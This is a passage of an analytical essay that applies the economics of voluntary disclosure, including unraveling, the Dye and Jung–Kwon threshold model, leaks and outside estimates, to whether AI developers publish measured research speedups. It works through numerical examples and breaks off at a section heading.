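# Silence about AI research speedups: disclosure when outsiders cannot tell what a developer has measured

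## Research speedups and why silence usually gives a firm away

Companies that build large AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those models in their own research. The models write code, launch experiments and sort through results, and some of that work goes into the next generation of models. The companies are best placed to find out how much this helps, and outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose to publish. Economists have studied the general problem since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more than the buyer. Their simplest result is that when a firm could prove how good its product is and keeps quiet, buyers should assume the worst. Later work found an important exception when buyers cannot tell whether the firm itself knows how good its product is.

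### The figure and its near relations

A research speedup is how many times faster a developer's AI research progresses because the developer uses AI. At 2x, the developer makes in one year the progress that would take two years without AI. A research speedup is easy to confuse with individual uplift, which is how much more productive one worker is with AI, and with the share of work that AI does, such as the fraction of new code that a model wrote.

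The three can differ a good deal. Suppose a project takes twelve weeks without AI: six weeks of a researcher's own work, and six weeks of waiting while experiments run on the company's chips. The researcher then gets a model that writes 90% of her code. She still has to specify the code, check it and repair it, so her six weeks shrink to three. The experiments take as long as before. The project now takes nine weeks, which makes the research speedup 12/9, or about 1.3x, while her individual uplift is 2x and the AI's share of the code is 90%. Even if her own part took no time at all, the speedup could not pass 2x. (The example is crude. A researcher with three spare weeks would start something else, or design experiments that need fewer chips, and either would raise the speedup.)

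Nobody has settled how to convert uplift into speedup for real research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, guessed that overall research and development would reach a 2x speedup when researcher uplift was around 3.5x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that 2x would require roughly ten times the uplift the company was observing. Redwood, an AI safety group, doubted this and thought that making researchers' labour about 40 times faster would yield much more than 2x. With estimates this far apart, an outsider who knew a developer's individual uplift exactly would still have only a loose idea of its research speedup.

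Individual uplift is also hard to measure. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but hardly matters to the project. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and METR's own staff, who knew of earlier findings that people overestimate their gains, gave the lowest value figures of any subgroup.

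Investors want to know the research speedup because it affects how soon a developer's next model arrives and what it costs to make. Rivals want to know whether they are falling behind and whether spending on AI research agents is worthwhile. Governments have the larger worry that AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find in their model that this would happen if a one-unit rise in model capability, on a composite benchmark index, raised research productivity by at least 15%. From reported uplift among AI engineers, they put the actual gain at around 9%, and rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and ask AI companies for better data, including the share of technical advances that AI produces.

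The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the uncertainty as an extreme planning problem for policymakers. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would fit into two, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists visibility into the automation of AI research as its first priority. A developer's speedup figure can also affect its obligations under its own policies. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", and the company has to judge each new model against it.

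### The unraveling argument

The classic theory concerns verifiable disclosure, in which outsiders can check a firm's statements, so the firm may stay silent but cannot lie. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller who prints "ten oranges" on a box, which anyone can open to check the count. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport it. Both models also allow the firm to be vague, so a seller whose box holds seven oranges may truthfully print "at least three".

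Suppose five AI developers have research speedups of 1x, 1.5x, 2x, 2.5x and 3x. Outsiders know these five figures and know that every developer has measured its own, but they don't know which developer has which. They value each developer at the speedup they believe it has, and each developer wants the highest valuation it can get. If all five stay silent, outsiders value each at the average, 2x. The developers at 2.5x and 3x would be undervalued, so they publish. Outsiders can work this out, so they stop valuing silent developers at 2x.

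| Developers still silent | Value outsiders give to silence | Who then gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, 1.5x, 2x, 2.5x, 3x | 2x | 2.5x and 3x |
| 1x, 1.5x, 2x | 1.5x | 2x |
| 1x, 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.5x |
| 1x | 1x | nobody |

Economists call this chain unraveling. At the end, only the 1x developer stays silent, and it would do equally well by publishing. The rounds are steps in reasoning and need not take any time. Grossman stressed that buyers need no past experience with the seller, since they can work through the whole chain the first time they see a blank box.

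Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, gives the general version for any spread of values. Write *x* for a developer's true figure and *v* for the figure outsiders assign to a silent developer. Every developer with *x* above *v* publishes, so the silent ones all have figures of *v* or less, and outsiders who reason correctly must set

*v* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *v*],

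which reads: *v* is the average of all figures no higher than *v*. But an average of numbers that never exceed *v* equals *v* only when every one of them equals *v*. So *v* has to sit at the very bottom of the range.

Milgrom's proof also covers vague statements. A developer can always publish its exact figure, so in equilibrium no developer ends up with a valuation below the truth. Outsiders with correct expectations are right on average, so if no valuation is too low, none can be too high. Outsiders therefore end up knowing everything that matters to them, whatever the developers choose to publish. This equilibrium relies on what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", in which the buyer assumes that anything the seller withholds is unfavourable. A skeptical outsider reads "at least 1.5x" as 1.5x.

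### What the argument needs

Firms do not publish everything. *Silence is Safest*, by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the examples of defendants who decline to speak and politicians who keep their old tax returns private, even though audiences view such silence with suspicion. The unraveling argument rests on five conditions, each of which can fail: disclosure is free, outsiders can check claims, the firm knows what its audience wants, the audience reasons correctly, and everyone knows that the firm has the figure.

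If outsiders cannot check claims, all five developers will announce 3x and outsiders will learn nothing. Grossman contrasted a count of oranges, which a buyer can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can test because "best" has no fixed meaning. A bare claim of "2x" is closer to the doctor's claim unless the developer lets someone examine its method and data.

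Whether a firm knows its audience matters because the audience determines which firms publish first. An investor may like a high speedup, while a regulator who fears that AI progress will outrun oversight may find a low one reassuring. If developers care only about such a regulator, the order in the table reverses, and the 1x and 1.5x developers publish first, until only the 3x developer is silent. Bond and Zeng studied firms that do not know which kind of audience they will face. This uncertainty alone does not stop unraveling, but if the firm also dislikes risk, silence can be the safer choice. In their model, firms with extreme values, high or low, then stay silent while those in the middle publish, so a developer's silence would not necessarily mean that its speedup is small.

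Each step after the first depends on the audience reasoning correctly. If the audience kept valuing every silent developer at 2x, the 1x and 1.5x developers could stay hidden. Milgrom noticed a related oddity in his game, which also has an equilibrium where the buyer decides to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He excluded it because he thought a buyer with precise information would not really throw it away.

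Then there is cost. The cost that matters most here is proprietary cost, the harm a firm suffers when rivals or others use what it discloses. Smith credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with adding a cost of disclosure to the model. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 0.6x in valuation. With silence valued at 2x, the 3x developer publishes and nets 2.4x. The 2.5x developer would net only 1.9x and waits. Once the top developer has left the silent group, silence is worth 1.75x, and the 2.5x developer publishes after all. Silence falls to 1.5x, the 2x developer would net 1.4x by publishing, and the chain stops with three developers still quiet. (A second stable outcome exists in which the 2x developer publishes as well. In both, some developers above the bottom stay silent.)

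It is unclear whether publishing a research speedup carries a proprietary cost. Smith's slides distinguish good news that encourages competitors from good news that discourages them. A firm that reveals strong demand for a product may draw in rivals, which hurts it. A firm that reveals a technical lead may scare rivals off, which gives it a second reason to publish. A 3x speedup might persuade a rival that the race is lost, or that research agents deserve a much larger budget. The underlying data, such as how a developer divides its computing power, look more sensitive than the headline number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes about fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and allows that commercial sensitivity could justify showing some of them only to auditors or key government officials.

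### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is a figure

The remaining condition is that everyone knows the firm has the figure. In Grossman's example, consumers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that one promising way to relax this assumption would be to make the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea.

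Silence reveals less when outsiders don't know what a firm has measured. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of a witness, and shows that unraveling breaks down when listeners doubt both what happened and how much the witness knows about it. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) had already found that a firm in this position keeps some bad news hidden even when publishing is free.

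A developer may stay silent because disclosure is costly or because outsiders can't tell whether it has measured its speedup. If cost is the only obstacle, outsiders know that a silent developer has a number, and they know roughly how high it can be, because the developer would have published a higher one. If outsiders can't tell who has measured, some silent developers have never done so, and their true speedups could be anything, including 3x. Those developers raise outsiders' estimate of all silent developers, which benefits one that has measured 1x. A confidential channel to an auditor would remove much of a proprietary cost, but on its own it would do little about a developer that can plausibly claim never to have run the measurement.

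Smith's rule of thumb is that cost is the more likely explanation for silence where managers clearly have the information. Where publishing costs little and investors cannot tell whether managers have the information, that doubt is the more likely explanation. He finds it hard to see how a firm could know nothing worthwhile about its own earnings, but clinical trial results differ because they arrive at times outsiders do not know. Ordinary bookkeeping produces earnings figures, and a trial already under way produces results on some unknown date, but a developer has to decide to measure a research speedup, and it can measure loosely or not at all. Grossman's seller knew how many apples he had, whereas a developer can choose not to find out how large its speedup is. The question is whether it can make its silence harmless by doing so.

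## The Dye and Jung–Kwon model: silence when outsiders cannot tell who holds the figure

In the original models, chance determines whether a firm holds a figure, and the firm decides only whether to publish it. Starting with this simpler case shows how much outsiders' doubt alone protects a firm.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would do their firm no commercial harm. He called information proprietary if releasing it could change the firm's future earnings. A forecast of this year's earnings is usually nonproprietary, because releasing it changes the share price but not the earnings. Dye offered two explanations for withholding such information, and later researchers took up the one in which investors don't know whether the manager has any information to release. Joseph Farrell, an economist, studied the same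 question at about the same time in *Voluntary disclosure* (Farrell 1985), a working paper from November 1984 that examined how robust unraveling is. Accounting researchers sometimes credit the model to both men. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, then supplied the equation that most later work uses and showed how the outcome changes with the chance that the firm is informed.

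### How the game runs

With a developer and its research speedup in place of the manager and the earnings forecast, the game has five steps.

1. Nature draws the developer's true figure, *x*, from a spread of possible values that everyone knows.
2. With probability *p* the developer learns *x*. Otherwise it learns nothing. Outsiders know *p*, but they can't see which of the two happened.
3. A developer that has learned *x* publishes it or stays silent. It can't publish a false figure.
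4. A developer that has learned nothing stays silent, since it has no figure to publish and no way to prove that it has none.
5. Outsiders value the developer at the average figure they would expect given what they have seen. If it published 2x, they value it at 2x.

The developer wants the highest valuation it can get at step 5 and cares about nothing later.

Step 4 makes the difference. A developer can prove that it has a result by producing it, but to prove that it has none, it would have to show that nobody in the company has ever run the analysis. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) calls this inability to prove ignorance a conventional assumption of the field. Announcing "we have not measured this" doesn't help, because a developer with a disappointing figure could announce the same thing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik,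 Lee and Suen, 2026) sets out a general version of the game and notes that its results would stay the same if firms could make uncheckable remarks of this kind, or could publish true but vague ranges.

The probability *p* is best read as the chance that the developer holds a figure it could prove. Smith notes that the same mathematics applies to a manager who is informed but can't convey the information credibly, and to one who doesn't care about the price. A developer whose staff strongly suspect a 2x speedup, but have no analysis that would pass an outside check, therefore counts as uninformed.

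The model makes two strong assumptions about *p*. First, Dye assumed that outsiders know *p*. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, remark that he did not explain how they would learn it. Second, the model assumes that whether a developer is informed is unrelated to the size of its figure, so uninformed developers are average. If developers with high speedups were more inclined to measure them, uninformed developers would be below average and silence would look worse than the model predicts.

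### Where the unraveling stops

Suppose each of the five developers from the earlier example, with speedups of 1x, 1.5x, 2x, 2.5x and 3x, has a one in two chance of having measured its speedup. If nobody publishes, outsiders estimate a silent developer's speedup at 2x, as before. The developers at 2.5x and 3x would like to publish, but they can do so only if they have measured.

| Who publishes, if they have measured | Value outsiders give to silence | Who else would gain by publishing |
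|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2x | 2.5x and 3x |
| 2.5x and 3x | 1.81x | 2x |
| 2x, 2.5x and 3x | 1.79x | nobody |

The 1.81x is an average that counts the 1x, 1.5x and 2x developers in full, because they are silent whether or not they have measured, and the 2.5x and 3x developers at half weight, because they are silent only if they have not measured. Once the 2x developer also publishes when it can, the average for silent developers falls to 1.79x. Developers that have measured 1x or 1.5x stay silent because outsiders then credit them with 1.79x.

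The chain of disclosures stops because fast developers that never measured their speedup stay in the silent group and keep its average speedup up. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".

As long as *p* is below 1, some informed developers hide what they know. Smith shows this with a manager who can have one of three values, and the same reasoning applies here. If every informed developer published, only those that knew nothing would be silent, and outsiders would estimate a silent developer's speedup at the overall average, 2x. A developer that had measured 1x would then do better by staying silent.

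### The threshold equation

In what follows, *m* is the average figure across all developers, and *F*(*t*) is the chance that a developer's figure is below *t*. When figures vary continuously, there is an exact disclosure threshold, x*, at which an informed developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Informed developers with figures above x* publish, and those with figures below it don't. *Value creation with dyes disclosure option* (Ostaszewski and Gietzmann, 2007) calls this policy "upper tailed".

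Some silent developers know nothing and others are hiding a figure. The chance that a developer knows nothing is 1 − *p*, and such developers have the average figure, *m*. The chance that it has learned a figure below the threshold and is hiding it is *p* × *F*(x*), and the average of those hidden figures is E[*x* | *x* < x*]. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer at the weighted average *v*:

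*v* = ((1 − *p*) × *m* + *p* × *F*(x*) × E[*x* | *x* < x*]) ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *F*(x*))

A developer exactly at the threshold gets x* if it publishes and *v* if it doesn't. It is indifferent, so *v* must equal x*. Putting x* in place of *v*, multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − *p*) × (*m* − x*) = *p* × *F*(x*) × (x* − E[*x* | *x* < x*])

The last two factors together are the average amount by which figures fall short of x*, counting a developer above x* as a shortfall of zero. This is the same as the area under the curve *F* between the lowest possible figure and x*. To see why, take a developer at 1.2x when the threshold is 1.7x. Its shortfall is 0.5x, and *F* counts that developer at every point from 1.2x to 1.7x, a stretch of exactly 0.5x. Adding up *F* over the whole range therefore adds up everybody's shortfall. The result is Jung and Kwon's equation:

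(1 − *p*) × (*m* − x*) = *p* × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from the lowest figure to x*

The left side is what the uninformed developers lose. They make up a share 1 − *p* of all developers, and outsiders value them at only x* although their figures average *m*. The right side is what the hiding developers gain, since outsiders value them at x* when their figures are lower. Outsiders' valuations are right on average, so the uninformed developers' loss must equal the hiding developers' gain.

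Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that the area under *F* is also the value of a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it turns out to be worth less. An informed developer holds something similar, because it can stay silent if its figure is low and still receive x*.

### Why there is one threshold, and why it falls as *p* rises

When x* is at the lowest possible figure, the uninformed developers' loss is at its largest, and the gain on the other side is zero because nobody is hiding anything. As x* rises to the average, *m*, the loss falls steadily to zero while the gain keeps growing. The two sides can therefore be equal only once, at a point below *m*, so an informed developer with an above-average figure always publishes, whatever the value of *p*.

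Smith gives a second proof that needs no calculus. Suppose there were two equilibria with different thresholds. A developer that is silent in both would get a higher valuation in the one with the higher threshold, and no developer would do worse there, so the average valuation would be higher too. But outsiders are right on average in every equilibrium, so the average valuation must be *m* in both. There can therefore be only one equilibrium.

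Kartik and colleagues prove that a cost of disclosure can produce several equilibria, whereas uncertainty about who is informed produces exactly one if disclosure is free. In the earlier example, where publishing cost each developer 0.6x, the chain could stop in two different places. A small amount of doubt about who is informed may be enough to leave a single equilibrium even when there are costs. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) combines the two obstacles, and its numerical example has a single equilibrium once the chance that a firm has nothing it can disclose goes above about 0.4%.

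Part of the reason is that silence occurs in every equilibrium of Dye's game, because uninformed firms have nothing to publish. Outsiders see it regularly and can work out what it means. Where every firm can publish, a full-disclosure equilibrium depends on how outsiders would interpret a silence that never occurs, and they could interpret it in almost any way. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies firms whose disclosure costs vary at random, and finds that whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists, the full-disclosure equilibrium fails a standard test of whether outsiders' beliefs are reasonable.

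Raising *p* puts more weight on the hiders' gain and less on the uninformed developers' loss, so x* must fall to balance them again. When *p* is higher, fewer developers are uninformed, so outsiders infer a lower figure from silence, and a developer just below the old threshold now does better by publishing. As *p* approaches 1, x* drops to the bottom of the range and the original unraveling result returns. As *p* approaches 0, x* rises to the average and silence barely lowers outsiders' estimate.

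### The numbers for research speedups

The equation has a neat solution when every figure between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average is then 1/2, *F*(*t*) is just *t*, and the area under *F* up to x* is (x*)²/2. The equation becomes

(1 − *p*) × (1/2 − x*) = *p* × (x*)²/2

which rearranges to (x*)² = (1 − *p*) × (1 − x*)². Write *s* for the square root of 1 − *p*. Taking square roots of both sides gives x* = *s* × (1 − x*), and so

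x* = *s*/(1 + *s*)

A developer is silent with probability *s*, because uninformed developers make up *s*² of the total and informed ones below the threshold make up (1 − *s*²) × *s*/(1 + *s*), or *s* − *s*². The share of silent developers that are hiding a figure is therefore (*s* − *s*²)/*s*, or 1 − *s*.

For research speedups, 0 stands for 1x and 1 for 3x, so outsiders think every speedup from 1x to 3x is equally likely.

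| Chance that a developer has a figure (*p*) | Disclosure threshold, and value of silence | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.83x | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1.67x | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 1.33x | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 1.18x | 10% | 90% |

With 100 developers and *p* = 0.75, 25 have no figure, and their speedups average 2x. Of the 75 that have one, the 50 with speedups above 1.67x publish, and the 25 below it, whose speedups average 1.33x, stay silent. Outsiders cannot tell the two silent groups apart, and because the groups are equal in size, they value all 50 silent developers at the midpoint of 2x and 1.33x, which is 1.67x.

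Silence suggests that a developer may have no figure, as well as that it may have a bad one. Outsiders initially think there is a 75% chance that a given developer has a figure, and they lower this to 50% if it stays silent. The penalty for silence is therefore mild. Outsiders' estimate of a silent developer's speedup is a third of a point below the 2x average, which is still two thirds of a point too high for a developer hiding a figure of 1x.

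Hiding also persists when outsiders are nearly sure that the developer knows its speedup. At *p* = 0.99, one developer in a hundred is ignorant, yet ten in a hundred are silent. Outsiders value the silent developers at 1.18x, although nine of the ten are hiding speedups below that. The silent share is the square root of the ignorant share, so it shrinks slowly. For it to fall to 1%, outsiders would have to be 99.99% sure that each developer had a figure.

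Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that an outsider can also work backwards from the price investors put on a silent firm to the *p* they assume. If investors treated a silent developer as a 1.5x developer, the formula would imply that they put the probability that it had a figure at about 0.89. Silence from a third of a large group of developers would imply the same *p*, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an outsider could learn very little from such a count.

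An outsider can reasonably be only so suspicious of a silent developer. Smith cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) that no policy the informed firms might follow would give silence a lower value than it has in equilibrium. At *p* = 0.75, outsiders would value a silent developer at 1.72x if informed developers hid everything below 1.33x, at 1.70x if they hid everything below 2x, and at 2x if they published nothing. The equilibrium value is lower, at 1.67x. An outsider who values a silent developer at 1.2x must therefore believe that *p* is higher than 0.75, or that speedups in general are lower than the assumed range.

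### How much depends on the assumed spread

Speedups may not run evenly from 1x to 3x, but widening the range changes very little. If figures ran evenly from 1x to 5x, the threshold at *p* = 0.75 would still be a third of the way up the range, at 2.33x, and half of all developers would still be silent. Smith shows that for a bell curve, too, the chance of disclosure depends on neither the average nor the width. If the bell curve has the same average and standard deviation as the even spread from 1x to 3x, the threshold is 1.68x, 47% of developers are silent, and 47% of the silent developers are hiding a figure.

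A lopsided spread matters more. If outsiders think that most developers are close to 1x and a few are far above it, with the average still at 2x, the threshold at *p* = 0.75 drops to 1.58x. Many more developers are below it, though, so 58% are silent and 57% of the silent ones are hiding a figure. These numbers assume an exponential distribution that starts at 1x. This shape may be closer to what outsiders believe about AI developers, and it produces more hiding than the table shows.

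Jung and Kwon's results imply that the threshold rises if outsiders come to expect higher figures across the board. If the whole range moves up by half a point, to between 1.5x and 3.5x, the threshold at *p* = 0.75 rises from 1.67x to 2.17x. A developer with 2x would have published before the shift but now does better by staying silent.

Jung and Kwon were more interested in the opposite case, where investors hear bad news from another source. Suppose a credible outside study convinces everybody that no developer's speedup is above 2x. The range of possible speedups shrinks to between 1x and 2x, and the disclosure threshold falls to 1.33x. A developer that has been withholding a figure of 1.5x now publishes it, because outsiders would otherwise assume its speedup was lower. Jung and Kwon point out that such a late disclosure shows the developer had been withholding the figure all along, unless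 the firm learned it in the meantime.

Real measurements are also imprecise. In Dye's 2015 version of the model, the firm learns only an estimate, and buyers value the firm at a weighted average of that estimate and their own prior expectation, with more weight on a more precise estimate. If outsiders gave a developer's estimate half the weight and their expected 2x the other half, they would value a developer that published 3x at 2.5x, and one that published 1x at 1.5x. If estimates are spread evenly from 1x to 3x and *p* = 0.75, developers still hide those below 1.67x, but outsiders now value a silent developer at 1.83x. The penalty for silence, measured from the expected 2x, falls from 0.33x to 0.17x, although the same share of developers hide their estimates.

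### An audience that reacts worse to high figures

So far the developer has wanted outsiders to believe its speedup is high. A developer that worries mainly about a regulator who finds low figures reassuring wants the opposite. Kartik and colleagues work out this case too, and it is a mirror image. The developer publishes figures below a threshold and hides those above it. Writing y* for that threshold, the equation becomes

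(1 − *p*) × (y* − *m*) = *p* × ∫ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*, with *t* running from y* to the highest figure

The uninformed developers are again the ones who pay. The regulator overestimates them on average, and underestimates the developers that are hiding.

When all figures between 0 and 1 are equally likely, y* is 1 − x*. At *p* = 0.75, developers above 2.33x stay silent, and the regulator treats every silent developer as if its speedup were 2.33x. The threshold is 2.17x at *p* = 0.5, 2.67x at 0.96 and 2.82x at 0.99. The shares of silent and hiding developers are the same as in the table.

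The symmetry does not hold when the spread is lopsided. At *p* = 0.75 the threshold for a developer facing the regulator is 2.60x, and only 40% of developers are silent. But the hidden figures average 3.60x, one point more than the regulator assumes. This would be a problem for a regulator, because silence misleads it most about the developers it most needs to know about.

An investor and a regulator could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same developer's silence. At *p* = 0.75, with the even spread, an investor who thinks the developer wants to impress investors estimates a speedup of 1.67x, while a regulator who thinks it wants to reassure regulators estimates 2.33x. Real developers answer to both audiences. In a model like this, the developer acts on whichever audience's reaction matters more to it, and outsiders may have no good way to judge which one that is.

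Silence protects a developer much better if outsiders can't tell whether it wants to look fast or slow. Suppose half of all developers want each, and all outsiders share one estimate. At *p* = 0.75, the silent group contains developers that know nothing, developers hiding low figures and developers hiding high ones. The low and high figures cancel out, so outsiders' estimate for a silent developer stays at 2x. Informed developers that want to look fast hide any figure below 2x, and those that want to look slow hide any figure above it. The silent share rises from 50% of developers to about 63%, and 60% of the silent ones are hiding a figure.

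Bond and Zeng, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, considered a firm that is unsure what its audience wants, for which silence can be the safest choice. In this example, the audience is instead unsure what the firm wants, and that is enough to stop unraveling. Even if outsiders were certain that every developer had measured its speedup, half of the developers would still stay silent, and outsiders would still value that half at 2x.

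## What makes silence safer or riskier for the firm

In the basic model, outsiders know only that a developer is silent and how likely it was to have a figure. People who follow real AI companies can also see when a company releases a model and how much better it is than the last one, so they can roughly estimate how fast its research is moving.

Suppose a developer has released several models, and outsiders think there is a 0.75 chance (*p*) that it has measured its own speedup. If they start out thinking every speedup from 1x to 3x is equally likely, then by the Dye and Jung–Kwon formula the developer hides any figure below 1.67x, and outsiders who hear nothing estimate its speedup at 1.67x. That number rises or falls with what outsiders can find out for themselves and with what they believe about the developer's measurements.

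### Proving that there is no figure

Most later models keep Dye's assumption that a firm can't prove its ignorance, without which unraveling returns. For example, *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, by Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, uses it in a model where the hidden fact is how risky the firm is.

Suppose an independent assessor could search a developer's records and certify that it had never measured the speedup. Developers without a figure average 2x, but silence is worth only 1.67x, so all of them would want the certificate. Outsiders would then know that any silent developer without a certificate was hiding a figure. The reasoning from the five-developer example would apply again, and silence would end up worth 1x.

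The effect is partial if only some uninformed developers can get the certificate. The threshold falls from 1.67x to 1.55x when half of them can, and to 1.40x when 80% can. Uninformed developers that can't get the certificate also lose. Their speedups still average 2x, but in the 80% case outsiders value them at 1.40x because fewer of the silent developers are truly uninformed.

It isn't obvious what such a certificate would have to cover. An assessor might confirm that no finished analysis exists, even though the developer could produce one from its logs in a week. The certificate would also go out of date as soon as somebody did the analysis.

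### When outsiders can find the figure themselves

Jung and Kwon considered investors who had already heard bad news from elsewhere. *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) instead adds an analyst to Dye's game. The analyst sometimes discovers the firm's figure, good or bad, and always publishes it.

If the analyst publishes the figure, outsiders know it whatever the developer does. The developer's choice therefore matters only when the analyst finds nothing, and it can decide as if that were certain. But the analyst's silence tells outsiders something about the developer. Write *g*ᵢ for the chance that the analyst finds the figure when the developer has it too, and *g*ᵤ for the chance that he finds it when the developer doesn't. The value of silence becomes

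*v* = ((1 − *p*)(1 − *g*ᵤ) × *m* + *p*(1 − *g*ᵢ) × *F*(x*) × E[*x* | *x* < x*]) ÷ ((1 − *p*)(1 − *g*ᵤ) + *p*(1 − *g*ᵢ) × *F*(x*))

This is the earlier formula with each group of silent developers scaled down by the chance that the analyst would have exposed it. The analyst affects the threshold only through the ratio (1 − *g*ᵤ)/(1 − *g*ᵢ). Silence is safer than it would be with no analyst if the ratio is above 1, and riskier if it is below 1.

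| Outsiders' source | Chance of finding the figure if the developer has measured it | Chance if it has not | Threshold, and value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1.67x |
| Leaks from staff | 50% | 0% | 1.77x |
| Estimates from released models | 50% | 50% | 1.67x |
| Estimates that an informed developer makes harder | 20% | 50% | 1.59x |

The possibility of leaks makes silence safer because staff can leak only a figure that exists. When nothing leaks, outsiders think it more likely that there is nothing to leak, so they value the silent developer more highly and it hides more. Frenkel and colleagues call this crowding out. But outsiders can make an estimate from released models whether or not the developer has measured anything. If they succeed equally often in both cases, the threshold doesn't move. The last row is a guess at how disclosure could increase, or be crowded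 in. In it, a developer that knows its figure publishes fewer details about its models, which makes the outside estimate harder.

Frenkel and colleagues also prove that more analyst coverage always leaves the public better informed, even when firms respond by disclosing less. In the leak example, of every 100 developers, the number that publish falls from 50 to 46 and the number hiding a figure rises from 25 to 29, but outsiders learn about half of the hidden figures from leaks. The average squared error in outsiders' valuations falls by about 16%. The gain is large because leaks can expose even the worst hidden figures, while the developers that stop publishing have figures close to the threshold, which outsiders were already guessing fairly well.

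In an extension of the model, a firm that kept quiet faces reputational damage or lawsuits when the analyst's report appears, and the harm is greater the more investors suspect it was hiding something. Some firms then publish as a precaution, but never all of them.

### Unreliable outside estimates

The analyst in that model is never wrong, but an estimate of a research speedup based on released models could easily be wrong, as could a rumour about an internal figure. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models outsiders who receive news that may be accurate or pure noise and cannot tell which. In its main case, the news can be accurate only if the firm itself has the information, which fits a rumour about an internal measurement.

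Suppose that everyone expects the developer to publish any figure above 1.67x. If it has measured its speedup, the rumour is right half the time and otherwise gives a random number from 1x to 3x. If it hasn't, the rumour is always random. Now suppose the developer says nothing. If the rumour puts its speedup just below 1.67x, the rumour could well be true, and outsiders value the developer at 1.72x. If the rumour puts the speedup just above 1.67x, outsiders conclude that the rumour is false, because a developer with such a figure would have published it. That makes it more likely that the developer has no figure, so outsiders value it at 1.78x.

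If there were a single threshold for publishing, a developer just above it would expect more from silence than one just below it, because outsiders would disbelieve a true rumour about a figure they expected the developer to publish. The equilibrium therefore has two thresholds. Developers with figures below the lower one stay silent, those above the upper one publish, and those in between publish with a probability that rises with the figure. The lower threshold is always above the one in Dye's model, so developers hide more than they do in that model.

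The result depends on the news being more accurate when the developer is informed. If an estimate from released models is equally likely to be right whether or not the developer is informed, there is again a single disclosure threshold. When the developer can hear the rumour before deciding whether to disclose, its threshold rises with the rumoured figure, but only up to a point. Outsiders ignore very high rumours that the developer doesn't confirm.

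### Waiting for outside news

So far the outside news has come when the developer decides whether to disclose, or just after. A developer that knows news is coming can also choose whether to disclose before it arrives. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) study this choice in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*. They start from the fact that a firm can't take back a disclosure, so by publishing it gives up the chance that good news will raise its valuation above what its own figure would justify.

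Suppose an independent study of the developer's released models is due next quarter and will be either favourable or unfavourable. The chance of a favourable result rises linearly from 0% at a 1x speedup to 100% at 3x. The developer cares equally about its valuation before and after the study. While the study is pending, it publishes only speedups above 1.79x.

A developer with a measured speedup of 1.7x shows why. If it publishes, outsiders value it at 1.7x in both periods. If it waits, they value it at 1.67x for now, 0.03x less than if it had published. There is a 35% chance that the study is favourable, in which case outsiders value a silent developer at 2.08x. If the study is unfavourable, they value a silent developer at only 1.42x, but the developer can then publish and be valued at 1.7x.

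Once an unfavourable study appears, every developer hiding a figure between 1.42x and 1.79x publishes immediately. They make up about 19% of the developers whose study turns out unfavourable. After a favourable study, nobody publishes. If one study covered the whole industry, several disappointing figures could come out together in the days after an unfavourable result. In the general model, Acharya explains, firms may stop all voluntary disclosure for a while before the news arrives, which he calls an "information blackout".

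The clustering of bad news occurs only when firms can also publish before the outside news. In the example, if developers had to wait for the study, more would publish after a favourable result (54%) than after an unfavourable one (47%). When they can publish first, those with high figures have already done so by the time the study appears.

### Several figures to choose from

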